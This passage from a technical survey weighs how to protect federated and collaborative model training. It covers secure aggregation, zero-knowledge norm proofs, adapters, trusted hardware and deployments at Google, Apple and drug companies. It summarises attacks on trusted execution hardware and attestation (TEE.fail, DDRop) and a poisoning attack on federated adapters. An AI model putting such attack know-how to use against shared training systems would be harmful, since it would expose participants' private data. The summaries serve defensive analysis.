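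A genuine attestation does not guarantee that a client is connected to the machine it verified. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden on the protocol that ties an attestation to an encrypted connection. An attacker can let a client verify a legitimate machine and then divert the connection to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this attack. The flaw affects working systems, including the one behind WhatsApp's AI features.

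Several attacks in 2025 and 2026 defeated the hardware itself. TEE.fail, from October 2025, could extract secret signing keys from current Intel and AMD processors using a device placed between the processor and its memory. The device cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). SecurityWeek reports that the attack also broke GPU attestation, because NVIDIA's protection relies on the main processor's.

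*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a device with $159 of parts that drops writes to memory. The processor then reads the old contents, which still decrypt correctly because the encryption does not show whether data are up to date. On Intel machines, this let the researchers forge the attestation of a machine running any software they liked. *DDRop* shows that replayed memory can go undetected on Intel's technology, although Asad and Grunseid, who take the protection as given, list it among the things that the hardware detects.

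Other attacks need no physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes how the operator of an AMD machine can read and change protected memory or forge attestations. With *SKYFALL*, an operator can recover data from inside an AMD processor. A third attack infers secrets from a program's pattern of memory use. Programmers can prevent it inside the protected software, according to Intel's *TDXRay* (2026).

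AMD and Intel mostly respond to physical attacks by saying that their products were never meant to withstand them. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix for TEE.fail, and Intel repeats in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such attacks are out of scope. There are exceptions. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from December 2025 for an attack that needed physical access, although AMD considered that attack outside the threat model.

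### When a participant owns the machine

How much this matters depends on where the machine is. An outsider attacking a cloud server must first get physical access to it, and De Meulemeester and colleagues name dishonest technicians, tampering during delivery and government orders as possible ways in. A participant in open training already has the machine in their building. An owner of eight B200 GPUs, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, can easily afford $159 for an attack.

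An attestation from such a machine therefore deters participants who would change a few lines of software, but not those prepared to open the case. Someone who opened the case could run any program, pass the check and send any update, so organisers would still need the loss test and the limits on update length that Covenant-72B uses.

If the machine stood in one bank's server room, that bank could attack it and read the other's records. The banks can avoid this by renting a cloud machine that neither of them controls. A cheating bank would then need help from someone inside the cloud company.

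Splitting the data among the parties limits the damage if one of them breaks its trusted hardware. In CrypTFlow, a party that extracts its own signing key can cheat unnoticed, but the other parties' shares were never on its machine, and the protection falls back to that of the underlying honest-but-curious protocol. In the design by Xue and colleagues, a server's owner who breaks into its hardware module can read the inputs of both sides.

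## How many users and how large a model are practical?

Whether a protected training run is practical depends on the number of users per iteration, the total number of users, the number of model parameters and the number of training iterations. Each affects a different kind of overhead.

With more users per iteration, each user handles more keys and secret shares, and the server has more proofs to check and more phones to wait for. Masked entries also get wider, but only by one bit each time the number of users doubles.

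The more users there are, the less often each one has to take part. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google trained a Japanese language model for Gboard, its Android keyboard, with 6,500 phones in each of 3,000 iterations. That is 19.5 million turns shared among 8.5 million phones, so each phone took part about 2.3 times on average. If ten hospitals trained a model together over the same number of iterations, with all ten in every iteration, each would take part 3,000 times.

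A protocol's per-entry work, including masking, committing, proving and uploading, grows in proportion to model size. Each training iteration repeats this work and gives a malicious participant another chance to sabotage the training.

### A budget for 1,000 users

With 1,000 users per iteration and 16-bit update entries, each user in the trusted setting uploads 2 bytes per entry. With an honest-but-curious server, the 2017 masking protocol requires 3.25 bytes per entry, plus about 96 KB of keys and shares. Armadillo, the three-round protocol by Ma and colleagues, assumes the same kind of server but also withstands malicious users, enforces norm bounds and finishes despite sabotage. It requires 32 bytes per entry, plus about 140 KB of shares and proofs.

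| Parameters | Upload, trusted | Upload, masking | Upload, Armadillo | Proving time, Armadillo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 32 KB | 148 KB | 660 KB | 15 s |
| 1 million | 2 MB | 3.3 MB | 32 MB | 16 min |
| 1 billion | 2 GB | 3.3 GB | 32 GB | 11 days |

Only Armadillo's figures for 16,000 parameters come from an implementation. The other upload figures are calculations, and the two longer proving times are extrapolations that assume a single thread's work grows in proportion to the number of entries.

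For the smallest model, masking makes the upload 4.6 times as large as in the trusted setting, mostly because of the 96 KB of keys and shares. If each user had 40 partners instead of 999, as in the sparse protocols, the keys and shares would shrink to about 4 KB. For larger models, the factor levels off at about 1.6 for masking and 16 for Armadillo. At 1 MB per second, a phone would need 32 seconds to send Armadillo's message for a model with a million parameters and nine hours for one with a billion.

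The 3,000 iterations of a run like Google's have to happen one after another, so proving alone would take 12.5 hours for the smallest model, 33 days for a million parameters and 89 years for a billion. Google's run took 38 days, or about 18 minutes per iteration, and proving for a million parameters would nearly double that by adding 16 minutes to each iteration. At that size, a phone that took part in three iterations would compute for about 48 minutes and upload 96 MB in total, which seems tolerable overnight on a charger. The server would receive 96 TB over the run, compared with 6 TB in the trusted setting.

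The server's checking time grows at a similar rate. Checking one user takes 15 milliseconds at 16,000 entries. If that time scales with model size, checking 1,000 users would take 16 minutes per iteration for a million parameters, but a company can divide the work among many machines.

Masking a million parameters is therefore practical on phones, and checking them is possible but slow. Ma and colleagues consider federated training generally impractical for very large models, like the one in the last row.

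### What would shorten the proofs

Proofs consist largely of exponentiations that can run in parallel. With perfect scaling, 64 processor cores would cut the proving time to 15 seconds for a million parameters and four hours for a billion. A hospital can buy such a machine, but a phone has only about eight cores, and they are slower than those of the laptop processor on which the 15-second estimate is based.

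Better proofs help phones more. RiseFL needed only 79 seconds at a million parameters, though it lets updates somewhat over the limit pass.

Lu and Lu reported the fastest result so far, a 0.02-second proof of a norm bound with LZKSA, but it may not be valid. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou (2026), in *TAPAS*, concluded that the protocol offers neither zero knowledge nor soundness. If they are right, a proof could reveal something about the update, and a cheating user might be able to prove a false statement. Their work competes with LZKSA, but unless someone refutes their analysis, LZKSA's timings are not evidence that checking an update can be that fast.

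Their own system, TAPAS, uses two servers that must not collude. Each user sends an encrypted update to the first server and the short key to the second, which adds up the keys and passes the sum to the first. The second server does the job of Armadillo's committee, and its work does not grow with the size of the model, so a laptop is powerful enough. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou report that, at 262,144 entries, TAPAS runs 93 times as fast as Prio and 17.5 times as fast as ELSA. The malicious-server version can identify whoever halts the protocol after the two servers have begun to exchange messages.

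### What runs in production

Google's older system computed updates on the phones and hid them with secure aggregation (first the 2017 protocol, later Willow) and random noise. This limited the size of the models and left many people out. Of the 35.5 million phones that were idle, charging and on Wi-Fi at some point during a 38-day period, 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received one but never finished it.

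Google has since moved the training into trusted hardware. Each phone encrypts its training data and uploads it once, and the decryption key goes only to attested servers that run a program listed in a public log. Google collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and trained for 3,000 iterations without waiting for any phone. An English model took three weeks instead of two months, and users typed as fast with it as with the previous model. Daly and colleagues have used the system for models of up to 10 million parameters. They expect much larger models to need GPUs inside the protected environment and faster links between the machines.

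The change also limits what a malicious user can do. A modified phone in the old system could submit any numbers under its mask, but in the new one the protected program computes every gradient itself, so a user can still submit false text but not an arbitrary update. Google also trains with differential privacy, which limits the length of each user's contribution before adding noise. The server-side program can now enforce that limit without a zero-knowledge proof. These protections depend on AMD's and Intel's hardware, in which attacks in 2025 and 2026 exposed weaknesses.

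*Learning Iconic Scenes with Differential Privacy* describes how Apple collects statistics on which kinds of photos people take at popular places, using cryptography to check what each iPhone submits. A phone picks one combination of place and category at random, encodes it as a list of zeros with a single one, flips some of the digits as noise, and splits the list between two servers. A malicious user could submit a list that distorts the totals, so the servers validate each list with Prio, which Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh (2017) designed to tolerate faulty and malicious users. Each group contains 150,000 phones, more than 20 times as many as in an iteration of Google's training. The users' workload is small because they send a single message and don't train a model.

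The best-documented recent run among organisations comes from the pharmaceutical industry. AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda adapted OpenFold3, a model that predicts how proteins and drug molecules fit together, to their confidential structures. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* reported the partnership in October 2025. Apheris, the company that ran the training, reports in *A new operational standard for industrial federation* that each partner trained on 16 H100 graphics processors for close to a month and sent updates of roughly 2 GB. The table lists the same size for a trusted upload of a billion parameters.

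Apheris describes the aggregation as "privacy-preserving" but names no protocol and mentions no defence against a partner that cheats. The partners vetted the software and passed security reviews before they joined. Apheris' *FEDERATED NETWORK* describes a further stage in which four founding partners also contribute measurements of how strongly molecules bind. Daly and colleagues mention similar systems for hospital records and for detecting fraud across banks.

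Of these deployments, only Apple's checks users' submissions with cryptography. The ones that train models rely on masks, hardware or contracts.

### Training a small add-on

The most effective way to protect a large model is to train only a small part of it. LoRA, the fine-tuning method used in the proofs of training, freezes each large matrix $W$ and learns a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices called an adapter. In an example from *FLoRIST* (2025), a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns has 67 million entries. With an inner dimension, or rank, of 16, its adapter has 262,144 entries, 256 times fewer.

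RoBERTa-large, a language model, has about 355 million parameters, while a rank-4 adapter on two matrices in each of its last eight layers has 131,072 entries. By extrapolation, a user running Armadillo would need about two minutes to prove that an adapter update is valid and would upload 4.3 MB. For an update to the full model, the user would need almost four days and would upload 11 GB.

Using adapters usually reduces accuracy only slightly. *Communication-Efficient and Accurate Approach for Aggregation in Federated Low-Rank Adaptation* (2025), which proposes a better way to combine adapters, describes their performance as typically comparable to that of full fine-tuning. Khazaei, Buyukates and Hatzinakos (2026) reduce communication further in *FedLoVA*. They adapt the query and value matrices, two of the matrices that a language model uses to relate words to one another, and found that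 the value adapters settle much faster during training. Users therefore train both but send only the value adapters. This reduced communication by up to 7.8 times compared with other federated fine-tuning methods, with comparable or better results on classification and text generation. In the RoBERTa-large example, sending only the value adapters would halve the entries to protect.

Adapters are hard to combine with secure aggregation, however, because multiplying the averages of their two halves doesn't generally give the average correction. Suppose the halves of Ana's adapter are the numbers 2 and 3, and Ben's are −2 and −3. Each adapter's correction is the product of its halves, 6, so the average correction should be 6. A server that averages the halves separately gets 0 and 0, and the correction disappears. FLoRA avoids this by having the server join the users' adapters side by side,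 but then the server must see each one, which secure aggregation prevents. FFA-LoRA freezes one half for everybody and averages only the other. This works with masks and halves the upload, but *FLoRIST* notes that training can be slower and the adapter less expressive.

Splitting the correction into halves also weakens input validation. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (2026) describes a poisoning attack on systems in which the server handles the two halves separately. If each half can have a length of up to 10, for instance, the correction they multiply to can have a length of up to 100. Users could prove a bound on the product instead, but every multiplication makes the proof longer. Freezing one half also helps here, since the length of the correction then depends only on the half the user sends.

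### Sending or checking fewer entries

Users can also send only the largest entries of an update. Tang and Zhu (2026), in *Secure Aggregation with Top-K Sparsification in Decentralized Federated Learning*, kept 1% of the entries and reached accuracy comparable to that of full updates. This would reduce a billion entries to 10 million. However, each user's largest entries are in different places, and those places can reveal private data, just as non-zero entries can reveal typed words. Tang and Zhu hide them with random masks and permutations. The work that depends on the full length of the update moves to an offline phase, which phones could run overnight.

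*PREAMBLE* (2025) divides the update into blocks and lets each user send a few of them. With 1,000 blocks of 1,000 entries, a user who sends ten blocks uploads about 10,000 entries instead of a million. Two servers receive short keys that they expand into shares of the whole update, so neither learns which blocks the user chose. Each user also proves that their message is valid. Neither the user's work nor the proof's size grows with the length of the full update, but the servers still have to process every entry.

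Other methods send the whole update but check only part of it. Checking a random 1% of the entries misses a single enormous entry 99% of the time, whereas checking random combinations of all the entries, as RiseFL does, would catch it.

*PINE* (Rothblum, Omri and colleagues, 2023) uses such combinations to detect updates whose squares wrap around. In arithmetic modulo 101, the squares of the update (10, 1) add up to 101, or 0, so it would pass as having length zero. The servers therefore also test the sum of the entries multiplied by random coefficients of −1, 0 or 1. That sum is small for an honest update but likely to be large if the squares have wrapped around. Users then prove a range for a few such sums instead of for every entry.

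In the trusted two-server baseline, users upload eight bytes per entry. Rothblum and colleagues calculate that their proof adds 0.49% to this at a million entries and 0.13% at 10 million, while earlier proofs added more than 1,500%. Their scheme allows for malicious users and keeps updates private even if one server is malicious. At a million entries the upload is about 8 MB, a quarter of Armadillo's, but the scheme requires a second server that does not collude with the first.

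### Keeping the first layers public

If a language model is already public, nobody needs to hide the layers that training leaves unchanged. *VeilTune* applies this to the case of a company that wants to train its own adapter on a client's private texts. The client runs the first 16 of RoBERTa-large's 24 layers on its own machine without protection. The two parties then use secret shares to run the last eight layers, which hold the adapter, and to update the adapter.

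| Fine-tuning on film reviews, two honest-but-curious parties | Time | Traffic per party |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 65.9 h | 67.4 TB |
| Adapter, first layers public | 2.5 h | 3.9 TB |

The figures for the whole model come from another team's hardware, so the 26-fold difference in time is less certain than the 17-fold difference in traffic. A trusted dealer supplies the triples, and counting them would add about a quarter to the traffic. The run covered 150 iterations on only 32 examples averaging 17 tokens. Reviews of about 100 tokens took 11.8 hours, and the short reviews took 27.7 hours over a slow network.

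Accuracy was 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points lower than in the same training without protection. Most of the drop comes from the rare, very large rounding errors that Dalskov and colleagues had found in smaller networks. The parties discard any iteration whose gradient is implausibly large, without learning which ones they discarded. They discarded about 10% of the iterations for the short reviews and half for the long ones. When the parties kept the corrupted iterations in another task, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 52.7%, close to guessing.

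Splitting the model this way can weaken protection much more than intended if the parties reveal intermediate results. Three earlier systems show the client some results computed with the adapter, such as the model's scores for the client's texts. In the most revealing of the three, a client that followed the protocol could use the intermediate results for a single batch of 32 film reviews to build a copy of the adapter that matched the original's predictions 99.2% of the time. VeilTune reveals the finished adapter to the company and nothing about it to the client, but it does not protect against parties that deviate from the protocol.

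*PriFFT* (2025) applies secret sharing to federated fine-tuning. Users and a server hold shares of both the model and its inputs. It was 2.23 times as fast as earlier secret-sharing methods and sent 4.08 times less data, without losing accuracy. Unlike secure aggregation, it also hides the model from the users.

### Ten hospitals instead of 1,000 phones

For a small group, protecting the updates from a curious server adds almost no computing time or traffic. *SecFD-FL* (2026) trains a model that forecasts electric vehicle charging demand, with five participants and 46,860 parameters. After the participants agree on keys once, masking takes each of them about 10 milliseconds per iteration and adds no traffic. Local training takes several seconds.

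Hospitals and banks can also run checks that would be too demanding for phones. In EIFFeL, where users check one another's updates, 100 users with 10,000 entries each exchange 94 MB per user. Each of ten hospitals would exchange data with about a tenth as many others, so its traffic would be at most about 9 MB for 10,000 entries and 0.9 GB for a million. A connection of 125 MB per second would carry 0.9 GB in about seven seconds, or six hours over 3,000 iterations. These estimates are extrapolations and leave out computation. For a billion entries, the traffic would take about two hours per iteration, so the hospitals would still have to train an adapter.

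EIFFeL would tolerate up to three cheating hospitals out of ten if none dropped out. A norm bound alone is not enough for so small a group, but EIFFeL can enforce other checks as well.

A server can leave out a late phone, but the drug companies needed all five partners in every iteration, so each iteration had to wait for the slowest. In Apheris's example, one partner finishes 24 seconds after the others, which adds 40 minutes over 100 iterations. The extra rounds of ACORN-robust would add at most a few seconds per iteration for such a group.
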